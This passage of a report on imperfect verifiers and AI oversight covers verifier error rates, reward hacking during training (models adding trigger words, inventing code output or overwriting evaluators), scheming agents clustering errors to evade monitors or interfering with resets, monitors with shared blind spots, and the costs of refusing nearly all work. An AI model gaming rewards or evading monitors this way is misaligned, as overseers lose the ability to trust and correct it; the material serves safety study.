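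Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Stronger models can still have a higher f, because f is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of programs right, the strong one gets 90% right, and every right program passes. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's wrong programs pass more often.

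If a verifier gives scores, resetting its threshold can correct for the stronger model. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which score answers, to compare wrong mathematical answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce. This correction isn't available for tests that only pass or fail a program, because they have no threshold to reset.

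### Training on the verdict

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores each 1 or 0, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. Right answers score r on average and wrong ones score f, so the learning signal is proportional to r − f, which is Youden's index.

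Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows if the errors are random. In the simplest case, the share of right answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × (r − f)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If r is greater than f, accuracy eventually approaches 100%. If the two are equal, the model learns nothing, and if r is smaller, accuracy falls towards zero. Errors that reduce r − f from 1 to 0.5 roughly double the number of steps needed. A model that never gets a question right can't learn from it, because the formula gives zero when p is zero.

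By this formula, training with r = 90% and f = 5% should eventually remove all wrong answers, whereas selection with the same verifier stops at 67%. The results differ because the formula assumes that the verifier's errors are random. If it accepts any wrong answer 5% of the time, each wrong answer earns 0.05 on average and each right one earns 0.9. But wrong answers that it always accepts earn the full reward every time, even if they are only 5% of all wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that when verdicts are fixed, the best policy approaches the original model's filtered answers as the penalty for departing from that model shrinks to zero, so the 67% ceiling would then apply to training too.

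Experiments with random errors mostly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the formula doesn't predict. In a different experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score by 21 points, although r − f was zero. Researchers disagree about the cause, but some suspect the model had already seen the test questions.

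Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained another Qwen model on programming problems. Reversing all the rewards in 20% of groups changed its average score by less than one percentage point, although the uncertainty range includes a loss of nearly three. When they replaced the tests with AI verifiers, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. They trained only one model with each verifier, and the two verifiers differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made.

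### Errors that a model can learn

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied different kinds of verifier error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on arithmetic and added one systematic error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier.

| Verifier's error | What the model learned to do | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Use a different format | Slower progress, similar final level |
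| Rejects right answers in English | Answer in Chinese, or confuse the language detector | A longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Get close to the answer | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Add the word to mostly sound reasoning | Stops at about 64% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Write code and invent its output | Falls to 0.6%, against 86% with a perfect verifier |

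False rejections mostly delayed learning because the model could find another way to give a right answer. False acceptances did more harm because the model could earn the full reward without being right. The verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so its soundness had fallen almost to zero.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the approximate verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct value. The narrower verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, apparently because it pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates. A better predictor combines how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start with whether answers containing it are more or less accurate than average. Behaviour that goes with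 wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to die out if it is rare.

These experiments used artificial errors, but Gupta and Joshi found similar results with real verifiers. In one study, an AI judge approved too many answers that began with a stock phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became that phrase. Errors that a model couldn't trigger at will did much less harm. For instance, incomplete programming tests raised one model's training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

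Goodfire warns that rewarding a model for cheating may also make it misbehave outside the training task, which would raise the base rate of misbehaviour in the activity that other monitors check.

### Thresholds for training and deployment

The best threshold for training a model is therefore not necessarily the best one for checking its work afterwards. Take a verifier with a d′ of 2 and a model that gets 10% of answers right:

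| | Threshold midway between the curves | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (r) | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 16% | 1% |
| r − f | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 37% | 81% |

For deployment, the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does, and the strict threshold is better if wrong answers do much harm. For training with random errors, r − f doesn't depend on those harms or on base rates, and the midway threshold gives almost twice the signal. Some algorithms also divide by the spread of the scores in each group, which can remove this advantage when right answers are rare.

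If the errors are systematic, a stricter threshold is usually safer for training too, because false rejections tend to cause delay, while false acceptances can cause collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that even among random errors, false acceptances did somewhat more damage at the same r − f. But they say it is still disputed whether developers should maximise r − f or the accuracy of accepted answers. They cite Plesner and colleagues in favour of accuracy, although Plesner's group says its experiment can't isolate that tradeoff.

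In deployment, the best threshold also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Iyengar tested this with an agent that fixes software faults. With one attempt per fault, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the faults, while submitting only patches that a verifier scored above 0.5 fixed 25.1%. The stricter policy did worse because the verifier rejected some good patches and the agent could not try again. A lenient threshold was best with two attempts, and a stricter one was best with four or more. Iyengar counted a wrong patch and a missing patch as equal failures, so a stricter threshold could be right even for a single attempt if wrong patches do harm.

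A verifier used to train a model may not work as a deployment check for that model. Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth training step. This restored progress in models that had stopped improving, but preventing collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. Even when accuracy recovered, the models usually kept the behaviour that the faulty verifier had rewarded, and that verifier still accepted nearly everything they wrote. A deployment check therefore needs criteria the model hasn't learned to satisfy, and both of its error rates need to be measured again.

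### When a check deters

A system that anticipates a check may behave better because of it. Suppose that a bad output gains the system G if it passes and loses it L if the overseer catches it, while a good output gains nothing. If the overseer's soundness is s, a bad output has an expected value of (1 − s) × G − s × L. This is zero or less when:

s ≥ G / (G + L)

The required soundness determines how many good outputs the overseer must reject. The last column assumes a d′ of 2.

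| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Soundness needed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as large | 90% | 24% |
| Equal | 50% | 2.3% |
| Nine times as large | 10% | 0.05% |

The soundness that matters is the check's soundness against the kind of bad output the system would choose. In the example with three kinds of bad output, a check with an average soundness of 86% wouldn't deter subtle sabotage if the gain and loss were equal.

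If the overseer inspects only some outputs, s is the chance of inspection multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in them. One audit then has a 32% chance of finding any given fault, so deterrence requires a loss at least 2.1 times the gain. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 69%.

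A heavier penalty may not reduce misconduct if the overseer can adapt too. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit, always finds a fault if there is one, and prevents 50 units of harm when it does. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 2% of outputs are faulty. If the system misbehaves less often, the overseer saves money by inspecting less, which makes misbehaviour attractive again. The rate of misbehaviour settles at 2%, whatever the penalty, and doubling the penalty only reduces the number of inspections. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system and its auditor, and notes that researchers have debated whether it holds in games with many rounds or players. An overseer can avoid it by committing to an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing.

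Deterrence also depends on what the system believes. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the Hugging Face hack, includes the agents' perceived risk of detection. It treats that risk as a known constant, but nobody has such a figure for real agents. The paper cites the economist Joshua Gans, who suggested that planting false data to reveal intruders could make AI agents more cautious just because such traps might exist. It also points out that publicising an audit gives agents who believe in it and can reach it a reason to attack it.

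The main objection to the deterrence rule is that an AI system may not make decisions the way the rule assumes. It may not care about being shut down or retrained, may misjudge the risk, or may follow a habit from training without considering the consequences. Developers can calculate s, but they may not know G and L, which describe the system's preferences.

During training, a similar rule applies even if the model doesn't compare its options. A cheating attempt earns a reward with probability 1 − s, and an honest one with probability of about p·r, ignoring honest wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Training favours whichever earns more. If the model can solve 80% of the problems honestly and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers, honesty earns more as long as soundness against cheating is above 28%. If the model can solve only 2%, soundness must be more than 98%. This fits a result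 that Gupta and Joshi report, in which models that could overwrite their own evaluator returned to cheating most readily when honest rewards were scarce. Giving such models easier problems could therefore reduce cheating without any change to the verifier.

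## Errors that cannot be undone

Penalties and retraining change what a system does next, but they cannot restore a database after an accepted output deletes the only copy. When a single bad output can do unacceptable harm, the overseer's average performance matters less than the chance that it ever accepts one.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an overseer makes N decisions, a share π of the outputs are bad, and the overseer misses a share m of the bad ones. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one bad output gets through is:

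1 − (1 − πm)^N

If a company's agents perform ten million actions a day and one in 100,000 is bad, there are 100 bad actions a day. A monitor with 99% soundness accepts about one of them. The chance that it accepts at least one is 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

| Soundness | Bad actions accepted per year | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
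| 99% | 365 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 3.7 | 1% | 97% |
| 99.9999% | 0.04 | 0.01% | 3.6% |

Bringing the yearly chance down to 1% would require the monitor to miss no more than one bad action in about 3.6 million. Demonstrating that would take testing it on about 11 million bad actions without a miss.

Most bad actions are not catastrophic, which lowers the risk. If only one bad action in 10,000 could do irreversible harm, the monitor with 99% soundness would have about a 3.6% chance each year of letting at least one such action through. But that assumes it catches catastrophic actions as often as other bad actions. If it caught only 20% of catastrophic actions, as with the subtle sabotage in the earlier example, the yearly chance would be about 95%.

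Misses may also cluster. Suppose the monitor catches everything on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a new trick gets all 100 bad actions past it. Its soundness is still 99%, but the daily chance of an accepted bad action falls from 63% to 1%. Clustering therefore lowers the risk of disaster if one error is enough to cause it, but raises the risk if it takes many errors at once.

The expected-cost rule still gives a threshold as long as the loss is finite. But if a false acceptance is a billion times as bad as a false rejection, and one output in 100,000 is bad, an overseer with a d′ of 2 should accept only about one good output in 6,400.

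### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions, or even one, can do unacceptable harm.

The formal version uses three quantities. The most that any one decision can cost is ρ, the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of:

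ρ × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up. The goal means little unless that damage is small compared with everything at stake. The total loss from T decisions can never exceed ρT, so, ignoring the constant, the limit is informative only once T exceeds k². If developers retrain after every 1,000 decisions, T must exceed one million.

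Christiano argues that ordinary training could reach this goal if developers could measure exactly how good each decision was. The standard proof doesn't cover neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. In a high-stakes setting, ρ may be as large as everything at stake, and retraining can't recover what the system has already lost.

Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the pieces. An overseer that accepts the same small error every day will keep doing so unless somebody recognises it as an error.

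Researchers have found the high-stakes half of the problem harder to formulate. Christiano's earlier post *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) discusses using a red team to search for catastrophic behaviour during training, but concludes that this can't work on its own. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output when a detector is good enough to train a model but takes too many resources to run on all the model's outputs.

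### A safety case that tolerates errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
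2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share below a limit, ε.
4. The deployment can tolerate an error rate of ε.

Restricting what the agent can do supports the fourth claim. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. The analysis focuses on the danger of sabotage, for example through faked data or false results.

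Buhl and colleagues write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They don't know which errors human judges would miss, so they assume that every error does as much damage as possible. The deployment is then safe enough if the agent is very unlikely to make Z errors in one run. For a run of 1,000 actions with independent errors, the chances are:

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance with an error rate of 0.1% | Chance with an error rate of 0.01% |
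|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.000008% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | Practically zero |

If one error is enough to cause a disaster, cutting the error rate tenfold makes a disaster about seven times less likely. If it takes three errors, the same cut makes a disaster about 500 times less likely.

A scheming agent would not make its errors independently. It could make no errors in nine runs and ten coordinated errors in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but one run in ten would reach Z = 10, compared with about one in nine million with independent errors. A limit on the average error rate therefore protects much less than the table suggests, unless developers can also show that errors don't cluster.

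Resets matter because they keep errors from accumulating across runs. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1%, the chance that any of ten separate runs reaches ten errors is about one in a million. If errors could accumulate across all ten runs, the chance of reaching ten would be 54%. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating.

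In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because developers can retrain the agent only after it has done the harm. Developers would need separate evidence that the agent isn't merely pretending to be aligned and that it will behave as well in unfamiliar situations as in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but expect this to solve only part of the problem. They also think it plausible that most of the errors human judges miss are harmless. They say current techniques can't support a strong version of the argument even when the stakes are low.

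### What a lower miss rate costs

Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, makes a more optimistic argument about extreme losses. An AI specialist receives a series of tasks and either acts on each one or escalates it. Acting on a task within its competence gains g, acting on a dangerous task outside it loses L, and escalating always costs p. A detector makes the choice. Compared with escalating everything, the average gain per task is at least:

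c × (1 − α) × (g + p) − π × m × (L − p) − r

In this expression, c is the smallest share of tasks that the specialist can do well, α is the detector's false-alarm rate, π is the largest share of tasks that are dangerous, m is the miss rate, and r is the cost of running the detector. If m stays fixed while the loss L grows, the middle term eventually exceeds any possible gain. The miss rate therefore has to fall in proportion as the loss grows, so a loss a thousand times larger requires a miss rate about a thousand times lower.

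Qian uses a standard result from statistics to argue that detection doesn't require a prohibitive amount of evidence, even when the potential loss is large. If a detector collects independent pieces of evidence and its false-alarm rate stays fixed, its miss rate falls exponentially with the number of pieces. The amount of evidence needed then grows only with the logarithm of the loss.

The table shows how this works for an overseer that adds the scores from several checks, each with a d′ of 2, and rejects 1% of good outputs. In the last column, one bad output in 1,000 scores like a good one on every check.

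| Number of checks | Bad outputs accepted if checks are independent | Bad outputs accepted if one in 1,000 fools every check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 700 |
| 13 | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 18 | 1 in 2.7 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Five more independent checks reduce the miss rate roughly a thousandfold, but the last ten checks barely reduce it when all the checks share a small blind spot. AI judges share far more errors than this, as Kohli's panel of nine showed, so the number of repeated judgments needed is unlikely to grow only logarithmically as the target miss rate falls.

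Qian proves a related limit. Suppose a monitor reads only an agent's messages, and an honest agent and a saboteur write identical ones. The monitor must let the same share of both through, because its decision depends only on what it reads. Adding monitors that read the same messages changes nothing. If the dangerous tasks look exactly like the safe ones, escalating everything becomes the best policy once the loss exceeds:

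((1 − π) × g + p) / π

If g and p both equal 1 and one task in 100,000 is dangerous, that happens at a loss of about 200,000. If some safe tasks have a feature that no dangerous task has, the specialist can keep acting on those safe tasks however large the loss becomes.

The logarithmic argument therefore holds as long as the overseer can find new kinds of evidence, for example by running the code, reading the model's activations or phoning the customer. The supply of new kinds is limited, and each may be harder to obtain than the last.

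The logarithm also covers only the cost of running the detector. Developers need labelled examples of dangerous tasks to train a detector and show that its miss rate is low enough, and the number they need grows in proportion to the loss. Qian points out that a well-run system stops producing such examples, so developers have to get them from past records, simulations or other systems' failures. The model also assumes that tasks arrive independently and that whoever receives an escalated task handles it safely.

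### Rejecting nearly everything

An overseer that can't get better evidence can still move its threshold. Qian writes that as the stakes rise, the same detector must slide "toward paranoia". One argument for this position is that the expected-cost rule already counts the value of the good work the overseer refuses. If the best threshold rejects 90% of good outputs, the other 10% are still worth having. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 10,000, the expected cost of using such a threshold was about 5% lower than that of rejecting everything.

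The opposing position is that needing a threshold like this is a reason not to deploy the system on the available evidence. The 5% saving in that example depends on a miss rate of about 0.05%. If the overseer missed 0.1% of bad outputs, using it would be slightly worse than rejecting everything, and few companies have enough bad test cases to rule out a miss rate that high. So the overseer's value would depend on the part of its ROC curve that the company knows least about.

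The second position is more convincing as a guide to deployment, although the first is right about individual outputs. The cost rule compares accepting an output with rejecting it, and takes the system's permissions and the overseer's evidence as given. A company that hasn't yet deployed the system can change both. If the best threshold saves only 5%, changing them would probably help more.

Rejecting nearly everything is not a safe default either. For the agents that take ten million actions a day, rejecting 90% of good actions would mean about nine million needless refusals a day to stop 100 bad actions.

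A false rejection can be irreversible too, for example if an overseer blocks an urgent security patch and an attacker exploits the flaw. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early advanced systems could, under careful conditions, do research that helps prevent later systems from causing a catastrophe. Refusing all of the early systems' work would sacrifice that benefit.

### Reducing the harm of a miss

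If a company can make a false acceptance less harmful, the overseer can use a more lenient threshold without any new evidence. The most direct way to do this is to make actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions by their effect on the outside world, from those that change nothing to those that are impossible or impractical to reverse. It also defines a "reversibility ratio" for each task, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the task begins.

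*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot before an agent overwrites a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. If a harmful action gets past every check, the system can restore the earlier state. Restoring a snapshot can't undo sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. *POLAR* (2026) gives the reviewer a score for how reversible an action is, along with the recovery steps, before anyone approves it.

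The benefit of snapshots depends on how often people notice the damage. Suppose a false acceptance does 10,000 times as much harm as a false rejection if nobody reverses it, but only 10 times as much if somebody does. If people notice and reverse the damage in 99% of cases, the average ratio falls to about 110. For an overseer with a d′ of 2, when 1% of outputs are bad, the share of good outputs rejected at the best threshold then falls from 90% to 17%. If people notice and reverse the damage in only 90% of cases, the ratio is about 1,000 and the overseer should still reject 56% of good outputs. The snapshots also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them.

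Human approval for the remaining actions also has limits. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched an AI system learn Atari games for four hours and blocked catastrophic moves, then a trained model took over the blocking. This prevented every catastrophe of a simple kind but only reduced more complex ones, partly because the game-playing system found situations that fooled the model. The researchers concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

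Delay gives slower checks time to finish. Suppose a thorough review takes an hour and catches 90% of the bad actions that the monitor missed. If the agents in the opening example had to wait an hour before any irreversible action, a bad one would get through about every ten days instead of every day. The delay matters little for a weekly report but a lot for an emergency response.

Narrower permissions limit the harm directly. Qian notes that if a spending ceiling caps the loss, the miss rate no longer has to keep falling. If each payment is capped at $100 and the monitor accepts an average of one bad payment a day, the average loss is at most $100 a day. An agent that could split a large payment into small ones would need a daily ceiling as well. Qian would also escalate any task outside a declared list, so that a forgotten category leads to lost work instead of a disaster. These restrictions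 should limit what the agent can do without limiting what its monitor can see.

### Exact checks

For some properties, an overseer doesn't need a suspicion score. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies language models that turn a written planning problem into equations for a computer to solve. The equations often run without errors but describe the wrong problem.

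An existing test for missing constraints cuts a resource to a thousandth of its stated amount and flags the model if the best achievable result changes by less than 5%, because such a small change probably means the model left the resource out. But a correct model's result may also barely change if the resource was plentiful and another limit matters more. Li and Hai prove that for every threshold above zero, there are correct models that this test always flags. At a threshold of zero, it never flags anything. So no threshold makes the test both useful and free of false alarms. The proof covers this type of test, not thresholds in general.

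The alternative is to test models against mathematical rules that every correct model obeys. For instance, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse. If raising the budget from 200 to 401 increases the lowest possible cost from 3,540 to 3,890, the model is certainly wrong. On 326 correct models, these exact tests flagged none, while the threshold test flagged 54.9%. Because of such false alarms, using the threshold test to filter candidate answers before a majority vote reduced the share solved on one set of simple problems from 43.6% to 29.8%.

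Li and Hai call their exact tests "sound" because a flag proves a fault. This report calls that property perfect completeness, and a test that has it can still miss errors. The exact tests caught 56% of the main kinds of error. When a constraint was missing, they caught 43% of cases using an annotated description of the problem, but none using the generated model alone. The threshold test caught 87%. Li and Hai calculate that, despite its false alarms, the threshold test becomes the better choice once a miss is at least 1.75 times as bad as having to review a flag. The ratio is far higher for irreversible errors.

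Preventing irreversible errors requires the opposite guarantee, that the overseer accepts an output only after proving it is safe. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to build such an overseer for AI agents in *FormalJudge*. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions and answers them from the record of the agent's actions. It also helps translate the requirements into a formal language, and a program called a solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

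In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the booking starts on 15 March. The solver confirms that the trip is within budget but rejects it because the dates don't match. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with a language model that judged the whole record directly. The table shows their results averaged over seven agents. Both methods used Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model.

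| Benchmark | Direct judgement, accuracy | FormalJudge, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 60% | 76% |
| VitaBench (breaking the user's constraints) | 66% | 75% |
| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65% | 94% |

The solver makes no logical mistakes, but the system is still wrong in 6% to 25% of cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the language model, which sometimes leaves out a requirement or gets a fact wrong. An agent that could mislead the language model about a fact could therefore obtain a valid proof of a false conclusion. The accuracy figures also combine misses with false alarms. The reference standard was a vote of three AI models, one of them Claude Opus 4.5 itself.

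An exact check protects best when it needs no interpretation. For example, a rule that blocks every payment above $100 depends only on the amount in the payment request, and no argument from the agent can change the result. But the rule doesn't check whether a $90 payment is going to the right person.
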